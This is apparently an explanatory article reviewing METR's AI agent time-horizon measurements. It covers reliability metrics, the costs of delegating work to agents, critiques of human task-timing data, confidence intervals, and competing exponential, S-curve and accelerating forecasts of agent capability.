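Strict grading explains some of the repeated failures. In one task, agents choose a restaurant for a dinner party from a folder of conflicting emails and listings. Across all models, they picked the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because they did not name the files behind their choice. Agents tend to repeat this omission when they retry, though many users would not mind it.

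Clustering also has an advantage. A user who knows which tasks an agent always solves can delegate those without checking the results, even if the agent's average success rate is poor. The relevant p in the formulas is the chance of success given everything the user knows about the task, so an agent becomes more useful if its failures are easier to predict.

### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure this and other aspects of reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found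 errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They computed twelve scores from the results, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

The score for consistent outcomes is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. It equals 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so the consistency range of 30 to 75 percent in the newsletter post is out of date.

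Two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent across the 15 agents, while overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

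The gain looks larger when measured as a drop in the shortfall from perfect reliability, which is 0.31 for the lowest-scoring agent and 0.13, less than half as much, for the highest. The overall score also had little room to rise, because even the least accurate agent handled failing tools almost perfectly. An agent can also score well on consistency by failing every time. The least accurate agent, at 17 percent accuracy, scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than several agents that are three or four times as accurate.

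The individual scores are more useful than the average to someone who delegates work. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, agents kept between 76 and 96 percent of their accuracy. An agent at the lower end could pass a company's trial and then fail once customers phrased their requests differently.

Predictability consists of calibration and discrimination. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, meaning that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate more closely. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user decide which results to check. The 15 agents have discrimination scores between 0.54 and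 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The most accurate agent scores 0.54.

Greater capability can even make results less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to tackle a task. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models and 23,392 attempts, average success fell from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 52.1 percent on very long ones, and the variability of results grew most in the models that did best on long tasks. Some of this pattern is arithmetic. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 50 percent, so it rises when a model's success rate drops from 95 percent to 80 and falls when the rate drops from 50 percent to 10.

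*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The test includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on easy questions in general, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Still, a person can answer such questions in moments, and even the best models score below 99 percent on them.

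Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why their pessimism could be mistaken. First, their choice of dimensions and metrics is partly subjective, although they settled on the metrics before running the experiments. Second, if accuracy rises high enough, the remaining failures may be too rare to matter, however unpredictable they are. They accept this in principle, which is why they demand 99.9 percent or more. Third, reliability may be improving quickly enough in absolute terms, even if it lags behind accuracy. Their own trend, extended as a straight line, would reach 100 percent in about three years. They reject that extrapolation because they expect going from 90 to 99 percent to be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. If equally hard steps take equal time, the failure rate falls in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The newsletter post does not estimate the slope of that line.

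### Does doubling the horizon halve the human work?

Kwa warned in his note for METR that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs help half as often, he expects the remaining failures to be more complex, so that each one takes more human labour.

The cost model gives two further reasons to expect less than a halving. First, in the logistic curve with a slope of 1, doubling the horizon from four hours to eight cuts the failure rate on four-hour tasks only from a half to a third. With a half-hour check, the average human time then falls from 2.5 hours to about 1.8. Second, the person still spends half an hour checking each task, however long the horizon becomes, so savings beyond that limit have to come from faster checks or from handing over longer tasks.

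Harder repairs would shrink the saving further. If failures became half as frequent but each took twice as long to fix, the total time spent on repairs would not change. This effect is limited, because a person who sees that a result is bad can throw it away and start again, which takes time T. But repairs take much longer than T when the fault is hard to find or when other work already depends on the faulty result.

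OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks are consistent with this. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents completed without help doubled from 23 to 46 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The share that still needed a person fell from 77 to 54 percent, a reduction of less than a third. At METR's recent pace, the time horizon would nearly have quadrupled in those seven months. TechRadar adds that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix. That supports Kwa's concern about time-consuming repairs, but it does not show whether each repair is taking longer than before. Kwa calls for detailed records, such as screen recordings, of the time people spend prompting agents,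 waiting for them, checking their output and writing code themselves.

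## Is human working time a sound measure of task difficulty?

Both the chart and the cost of delegating a task depend on how long the task takes a person. METR times people on some tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Some critics find fault with these figures, while others think working time is the wrong measure of difficulty for a machine, however carefully it is measured.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

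Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), praised METR's tasks but called the chart's vertical axis arbitrary. In one of their examples, counting the words in a passage, the time a person needs depends almost entirely on the passage's length. A simple program can do this without error at any length, while early GPT models had trouble counting a dozen words. Marcus and Davis thought someone could probably assemble one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another that take 20 minutes, with GPT-4 scoring 50 percent on both. GPT-4's published horizon of 4 minutes would then reflect METR's choice of tasks more than GPT-4's ability.

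*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the same objection to larger achievements. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's feat was three fifths as hard as Shannon's. A reader replied that the chart shows an empirical regularity, which can be useful without a theory behind it. The error rate of language models also falls predictably as they grow, and nobody has derived from first principles why this should predict their performance on so many tasks.

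METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, which excludes some of the counterexamples. It rules out searching a 10-million-word text because many people could share the work, and counting the words in a long passage would be excluded for the same reason. But time then tracks difficulty only among carefully selected tasks, so researchers have to check the relationship again for each new collection.

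Human working time is strongly related to AI success on METR's original software tasks, where it accounts for about four fifths of the variation in success rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats the time horizon on another benchmark as meaningless if doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. That multiplier averages about 1.8 on METR's own software suite. METR found only a weak relationship between task length and success on questions about videos.

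Human working time appears to fail as a measure of difficulty on one software benchmark. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, includes the price of each job, which should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. OpenAI found that price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa wrote in his January 2026 note for METR that he still did not know why. Freelance prices may also depend on urgency and on what the client can afford, so price may be a poor proxy for working time.

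Another problem, raised in *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026), is that about a third of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions. HCAST is the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute. A task is easy for a model trained on its solution, however long it takes a person. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite, and eleven of those 35 consist of tasks with public solutions.

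### The people behind the times

Witkin objects mainly to the people METR timed. For HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, and METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional contacts. The 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite had 286 successful attempts, about three per task. Witkin argues that three people from one social network cannot represent software engineers in general.

The small number of testers matters less than how narrowly they were selected. Random errors on individual tasks mostly cancel out when METR fits a curve to the whole suite. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14 percent. A bias shared by all the testers does not cancel out. If METR's testers as a group differed from typical engineers by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong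 by a factor of 2.3. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that error would move forecast dates by a little over four months.

The direction of such a bias is unclear. Most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which suggests that they were faster than average, although Kwa thinks that engineers at leading AI companies would be faster still. Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, at $50 to $100, so testers earned more by working slowly. METR partly offset this with bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that testers spent on the task, and the fastest person received the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that takes eight hours on average, a tester on $100 an hour could earn an extra $100 by taking an hour longer, or an $800 bonus by finishing first, so someone with no hope of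 finishing first still had a reason to work slowly.

METR averages people's times using the geometric mean, which makes the recorded times shorter than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25 percent longer across the suite. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But an attempt that fails after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, which is why counting failures raised the horizons in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

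The longest tasks often have no measured human times to average. METR (2026) had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, but on only five of 31 in the January 2026 revision. Across the whole revised suite, 29 percent of the human times were expert estimates.

### A newcomer's two hours

The people METR timed were new to the code they worked on. Someone who maintains a project already knows where the relevant function is, how to run the tests and which fixes have failed before. Suppose a newcomer takes two hours to make a repair and spends 90 minutes of that learning these things. The maintainer would need only 30 minutes.

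This can change whether delegating saves time. If an agent succeeds half the time and checking its result takes half an hour, delegating a two-hour task saves time on average. For the maintainer, checking the result takes as long as making the repair, so delegating loses time. An agent's horizon therefore overstates its value to people who know their code well.

The gap between newcomers and maintainers could also affect the trend. If learning the project always took 90 minutes, a maintainer would need 30 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer 2 hours, and 38.5 hours for one that takes a newcomer 40. A rise in the horizon from 2 hours to 40 would then be a 20-fold increase in newcomers' time but a 77-fold increase in maintainers' time. But longer tasks usually require knowledge of more of the code. If learning takes up the same share of a newcomer's time on every task, the ratio between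 the two times is constant and the horizon grows equally fast on both measures.

### Errors that grow with task length

METR's reply that a constant error leaves the slope unchanged fails if the error grows or shrinks as tasks get longer. A simple way to describe such an error is

recorded time = a · (true time)^γ.

The factor a moves the whole line up or down. The exponent γ changes its slope, so the true doubling time is γ times the published one. If γ is above 1, METR overstates long tasks more than short ones, and real progress is slower than the chart suggests. If γ is below 1, real progress is faster.

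Kwa argues that even this kind of error makes little difference, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR's times are right for the shortest tasks but double the true times for the longest, correcting them removes one of those doublings. A doubling time of 7 months then becomes 7.6 months.

The recent trend is far more sensitive to errors in estimated task times because it covers fewer doublings. Going from 2 hours to 40 takes 4.3 doublings. If the 40-hour tasks actually take 20 hours, there were only 3.3 doublings, and the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 4.7. If they take 13 hours, it rises to 5.7 months. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that consistently misjudging how long the longer tasks take could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

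The chart could instead understate how fast agents have improved. If stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, the longest times would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not check for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

### Converting time into difficulty

Fithian and his coauthor Drew Nguyen, both statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, built two statistical models around their flexible curve for converting human time into difficulty. The first changes one term in METR's logistic curve:

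log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · f(log₂ t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time and α is the agent's ability. The function f is the flexible curve, which can bend to fit the data but never falls. Both f and β are the same for all 26 AI models.

The second model gives each task its own difficulty, equal to f(log₂ t) plus two random amounts, one shared by all tasks in the same family and one specific to the task. The model also allows for the tendency of repeated attempts at the same task to end the same way. Its horizons are marginal, meaning that they are averaged over tasks of varying difficulty at each length.

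They repeatedly fitted both models to about four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both did better on all twelve of their scores than METR's logistic curve with a shared slope. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, for which the flat stretch of f between 2 and 30 minutes matters most. For the strongest AI models, all three methods fit nearly the same curve.

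Fithian and Nguyen conclude that human time predicts difficulty well across METR's whole suite but poorly within the flat stretch. They also find that the ability scores from their second model, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than that model's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of task length. The steady growth still stands, and Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute it, but the hours on the axis are less trustworthy.

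Their analysis cannot fully answer Witkin, or Marcus and Davis. It assumes that the tasks represent real work, that one number for difficulty and one for ability are enough, and that human time means the same thing on every task and is measured well. It also does not cover tasks longer than 30 hours, where f could flatten or steepen again. Horizons would rise sharply with little improvement in the agents if f flattened, and would stall while agents kept improving if it steepened.

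Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. On an interval scale, each extra unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. The lack of such a scale undermines claims that one model was a bigger leap than another. A forecast of when agents will complete half of all 200-hour tasks needs a well-defined set of those tasks, but not an interval scale.

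### Inferring difficulty from AI results

Timing people is expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to infer human times from the record of which AI models solve which tasks. They used a standard formula from item response theory:

p(success) = σ( a · (θ − b) ).

θ is the ability of the AI model and b the difficulty of the task, while a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. They then compared the difficulty of METR's tasks with the logarithm of their human times and found a close fit to a straight line (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. With this line, they can convert the difficulty of any task that models have attempted into hours.

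They checked the method on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges with records of how quickly people first solved each one. For 92 percent of the challenges, the predicted time was between half and twice the real one. The correlation was only moderate (R² = 0.45), and they left out every challenge that no model solved.

By this method the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven, although the best model's horizon is only about two hours. Liu and colleagues go too far in calling this independent validation of METR's trend, because they use METR's own human times to convert difficulty into hours, so any error in those times carries over. The method also can't detect the mismatch that Marcus and Davis describe, because it assigns a long human time to a task that is quick for people but hard for AI models.

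### Measuring in dollars

METR has also proposed an expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents tend to do better below that budget and people above it. This measure uses the size of the improvement, whereas the time horizon records only success or failure. It also includes the cost of computing.

METR used human working time to measure difficulty on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors told METR that a 1 percent speedup takes around 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had agents try to improve a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, with horizons of up to about $3,000, which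 pays for 20 hours of human work, or a speedup of a little over 1 percent.

The result rests on an even smaller human sample than the one Witkin criticizes. It uses two interviews, supplemented by an AI model's guesses about the effort behind past contributions. The method also works only for problems with a numerical target and fairly steady progress. If agents stop falling behind people on large budgets, the expenditure horizon will not exist, because the curves will no longer cross.

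### Comparing agents with the people METR timed

METR's chart requires agents to succeed half the time at every task length, but the people it timed did not manage that. Their own fitted curve crosses 50 percent at 98 minutes and falls to 22 percent at 16 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026), a post on LessWrong, therefore proposes a horizon relative to human reliability: the longest task on which an agent succeeds at least as often as those people. If both success curves have the form logit(p) = α − β · log t, they cross at

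log t* = (α_agent − α_human) / (β_agent − β_human).

GPT-5's crossing point is 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The measure is extremely sensitive to its denominator, which approaches zero as an agent's curve becomes nearly as shallow as the human one, sending the horizon to infinity. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of 0.58, against 0.38 for people, and a horizon of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40 and a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking that number literally, and it was written before METR discovered that its own fitting procedure had made the curves too shallow.

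The human curve matters just as much. If people had succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. METR plays down its human success rates because it gave people too little incentive to finish long tasks. Someone who gives up on a 16-hour task after two hours counts as a failure, even if they could have completed it, so the comparison with people favors agents most on the longest tasks. A stronger comparison would require paying several skilled people to work on the same task for days, and Kwa describes even timing people on the original, mostly shorter tasks as very expensive.

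## Can the data tell exponential growth from other curves?

METR has few long tasks because timing people on them is expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, Lee calculates, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to make time for it. Only five of the 228 tasks in the revised suite take a person more than 16 hours. The newest models' horizons depend heavily on those five and on the 26 that take between 8 and 16 hours, so the top of the chart is the least certain part. That is also where a steady exponential, a plateau and an acceleration would differ most.

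### Error bars at the top of the chart

METR publishes a 95 percent confidence interval with its horizons.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised suite | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, revised suite | 11 h 59 min | 5 h to 66 h | 13 |

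To compute an interval, METR's program draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the success curve to each draw, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons. Some draws leave out most of the long tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, which pushes the fitted horizon far beyond the longest task. As a result, the upper end of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is less than 2.5 times the lower end.

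METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound of 16 hours, and it comes from an early version of the model from February or March 2026. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* puts the version launched in April at 40.3 hours, based on Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This estimate assumes that the past relationship between the index and time horizon still holds, so it can't be used to tell whether horizons have begun to level off.

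Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, then estimated at about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. The range from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Lee concludes that nobody can tell from this data point whether progress accelerated in early 2026.

Because all the models attempt the same tasks, comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest. For models since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. That range still allows anything from fivefold to elevenfold growth in a year.

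### What METR's modelling choices change

Barry's March 2026 note for METR examines how much the results depend on the analysis. Until METR removed it, the penalty on steep slopes flattened every curve, which affected strong and weak models differently. A strong model succeeds at most of the suite, so most of the data lie to the left of the point where its curve crosses 50 percent, and flattening the curve moves that crossing to the right. For a weak model, the crossing moves to the left. The penalty therefore made the trend look slightly steeper than it was. For the newest models, the correction of up to 20 percent amounts to about five weeks of progress at the recent pace.

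Barry then tried other defensible choices. Most of them shorten the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published estimate after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15 percent shorter |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Tasks without public solutions only | 7 h 11 min |
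| Both of the last two | 5 h 20 min |

The adjustment for errors in the human times is very uncertain. Barry added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extended that relationship back to zero error. He could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60 percent.

Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' horizons by only 5 to 10 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception because of a few public RE-Bench problems. On four of them, success rates rose from 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100, 100, 86 and 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimization problems. Barry suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a model's horizon.

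All these estimates lie within METR's published interval, but they matter for the shape of the trend because they affect the newest models most. The published figures imply that the horizon doubled about every 3.3 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.6, a year later. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time over that year was about 5 months, which is still shorter than the original seven months but removes much of the apparent acceleration.

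### Four trends through the same points

Fithian and Nguyen point out that METR computes horizons without using release dates. The straight-line trend is therefore a finding rather than a product of the method, though other curves might fit the points just as well.

Moss, whose reanalysis also questioned the 80% horizons, fitted four trends to results on the revised suite for models up to GPT-5.2. His statistical model gives each AI model an ability score that rises linearly with the logarithm of its horizon, so a linear trend in ability corresponds to METR's exponential trend in horizon. A quadratic trend bends upward, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling. Moss found that the four trends were almost equally good at predicting results left out of the fit.

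| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never |

Moss apparently means a calendar month of about 730 hours. At his doubling time of 4.3 months, a time horizon of about five hours in late 2025 would grow to METR's working month of 167 hours about a year before September 2028.

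Kwa objected that Moss had left out the models from 2019 to 2022. Over the whole period, he expected a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law to fit best. Moss added the older models, and the four trends still fit almost equally well. The longer series has a kink in 2024 that none of the smooth curves captures well. He thought two straight lines, joined at about the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, looked like a better fit than one, and would have liked to try them.

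Although the curves fit about equally well, Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential, and when he let the data set the power law's curvature, it bent upward. The data still can't rule out a saturating curve, because it can follow the same points and then flatten just beyond them. Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data didn't help determine that date, since the estimate hardly moved from his starting assumption.

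METR's November 2026 results don't settle which curve is right. Doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours would reach 730 hours in late February 2028. That date is closest to the power law's forecast, but it is only days before the linear trend's interval begins. Moss warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth might already have passed its fastest point. They used METR's original horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. Their simplest curve is

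h(t) = γ · σ(δ₁t + δ₂),

where h is the 50% horizon, t the release date, γ the ceiling and σ the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates. Growth in hours is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling. The best fit put that point on 6 June 2025. METR had considered an S-curve too but had found an inflection point far in the future.

The two results differ largely because the teams measured errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves, so a 10 percent miss is 14 minutes for GPT-5 but about half a minute for GPT-4. Once squared, the GPT-5 miss counts more than 600 times as much. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on models released since late 2024, whose horizons had risen roughly linearly.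 The S-curve's mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, also reflects the choice to fit horizons rather than their logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Their second curve has a mechanism behind it. They treat an AI model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t)).

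Here b is the quality of base models and r is the quality of reasoning, which counts as zero for models without reasoning training. Each follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's original trend until 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

Models released since then have not followed either curve. GPT-5, released two months after the first curve's inflection point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours. On the revised suite, where GPT-5 scores higher, the implied ceiling is about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that with a horizon of 12 hours, although the lower end of its interval is five hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is more than five times the seven-hour ceiling.

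The second curve allowed a longer horizon. Starting from GPT-5, a doubling every seven months gives roughly 7 hours in July 2026. Reasoning was near half its final quality when GPT-5 was released, so further improvement could at most double the horizon to about 14 hours, or just over 20 hours on the revised suite's scale. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is well above that too, unless METR's estimates of how long its new long tasks take humans are about double the true times.

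The proposed mechanism could be right even if the fitted curve is wrong. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of k evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then more and more slowly as one technology after another matures, and levels off after the last. On a logarithmic chart, the slope drops by a step each time a technology matures. For the line to stay straight for seven years, new technologies must therefore arrive about as fast as the old ones run out, and a straight line so far doesn't guarantee that another will arrive. This version of the argument is hard to test, because anyone can attribute continued growth to a technology that the model left out. Ge and colleagues considered both their curves and continued exponential growth plausible.

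### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

METR replies that an S-curve is a poor choice while growth shows no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where growth will level off.

The algebra shows how little the early data contain. If E is the horizon that a pure exponential would reach and K is the ceiling, the S-curve gives

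h = E / (1 + E/K).

Suppose the S-curve's ceiling is 100 hours. The S-curve is 1 percent below the exponential at a measured horizon of 1 hour, 10 percent below at 10 hours, and 40 percent below at 40 hours. The gap reaches a factor of two only at the inflection point, at 50 hours. A factor of two is roughly METR's usual margin of error in each direction for a single model, so one measurement could miss the slowdown until the curve was halfway to its ceiling. Several models in a row would show it sooner, if the suite still had tasks they failed.

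This reply weakens the case for any particular plateau, but it doesn't show that there is none. METR's 2025 comparison showed that an exponential fits much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Neither result is much evidence for or against a ceiling several doublings above the newest model.

### Growth faster than exponential

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa accepts an argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. An AI with fully general intelligence would not begin to fail at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend line must bend upward before then.

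Forecasts depend heavily on how sharply the curve bends. The model used by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a parameter for how much harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before, called the doubling difficulty growth factor. According to Kwa, changing this factor alone can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI able to take over coding, between 2028 and 2050. He adds that there is little data on the factor's value.

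A simplified version shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

D · (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g) months.

If g is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only D / (1 − g) months. With D at 3.6 months and a starting horizon of 40 hours:

| Factor g | Next four doublings | One working year (2,000 hours) | 125 working years | Infinite horizon |
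|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 months | 16 months | 26 months | 36 months |
| 1 (exponential) | 14 months | 20 months | 45 months | never |
| 1.1 | 17 months | 26 months | 84 months | never |

After four doublings, each case is about two months from the next. Their horizons differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than the error in a single METR measurement. By the time the horizon reaches 125 working years, the fastest and slowest cases are almost five years apart.

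Some evidence of acceleration comes from inside one company. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI's help with research. Naam counters that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

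Even a real acceleration might only replace one straight line with a steeper one. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* describes METR's chart this way, with growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. If growth were steadily accelerating, the doubling time should have kept shrinking during 2026. But METR's November estimate of the doubling time is longer than its January estimate for models since 2024, although the two cover different suites and periods.

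*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a second straight stretch. Even if AI helps to build better AI, each round of improvement takes time to design, train and test. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero. He thinks rounds are more likely to shorten until they reach some minimum. Growth would accelerate as rounds shortened, settle into a faster exponential, and later level off as the remaining improvements ran out.

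An infinite time horizon would also be less dramatic than it sounds. Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. A machine that never fails has an infinite mean time between failures, but its reliability is 100 percent. An agent with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's suite, but it might still be bad at learning on the job or at other skills the suite does not test.

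### From error rates to horizons

Whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the choice of measure. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reports that accuracy on HCAST alone predicts METR's straight-line trend. If tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to 30 hours, for example, the range would cover almost 11 doublings. Each doubling of the horizon would then put roughly one eleventh of the tasks within reach and raise the score by about 9 percentage points, so exponential growth in the horizon would appear as linear growth in the score.

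Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, make a similar point about errors. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability ε, and any failure ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the success threshold q gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε.

At a threshold of 50 percent, the horizon n is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate ε doubles the horizon. The horizon grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, and it grows exponentially if the error rate falls by the same percentage every month.

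An error rate that halves every 3.6 months would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent in about a year.

| Error per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% | 277 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

If a person needs five minutes per step, the horizon grows from just under 6 hours to 58. Someone who gives the agent only 10-step tasks sees its success rate rise from 90 to 99 percent, while someone with 1,000-step tasks sees it rise from near zero to about a third. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers in similar positions. One checks an agent's code every few hours and soon has little accuracy left to gain, while the other wants to delegate longer and longer tasks and keeps benefiting as the agent improves. Neither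 the error rate nor the horizon is the right measure of progress for both engineers.

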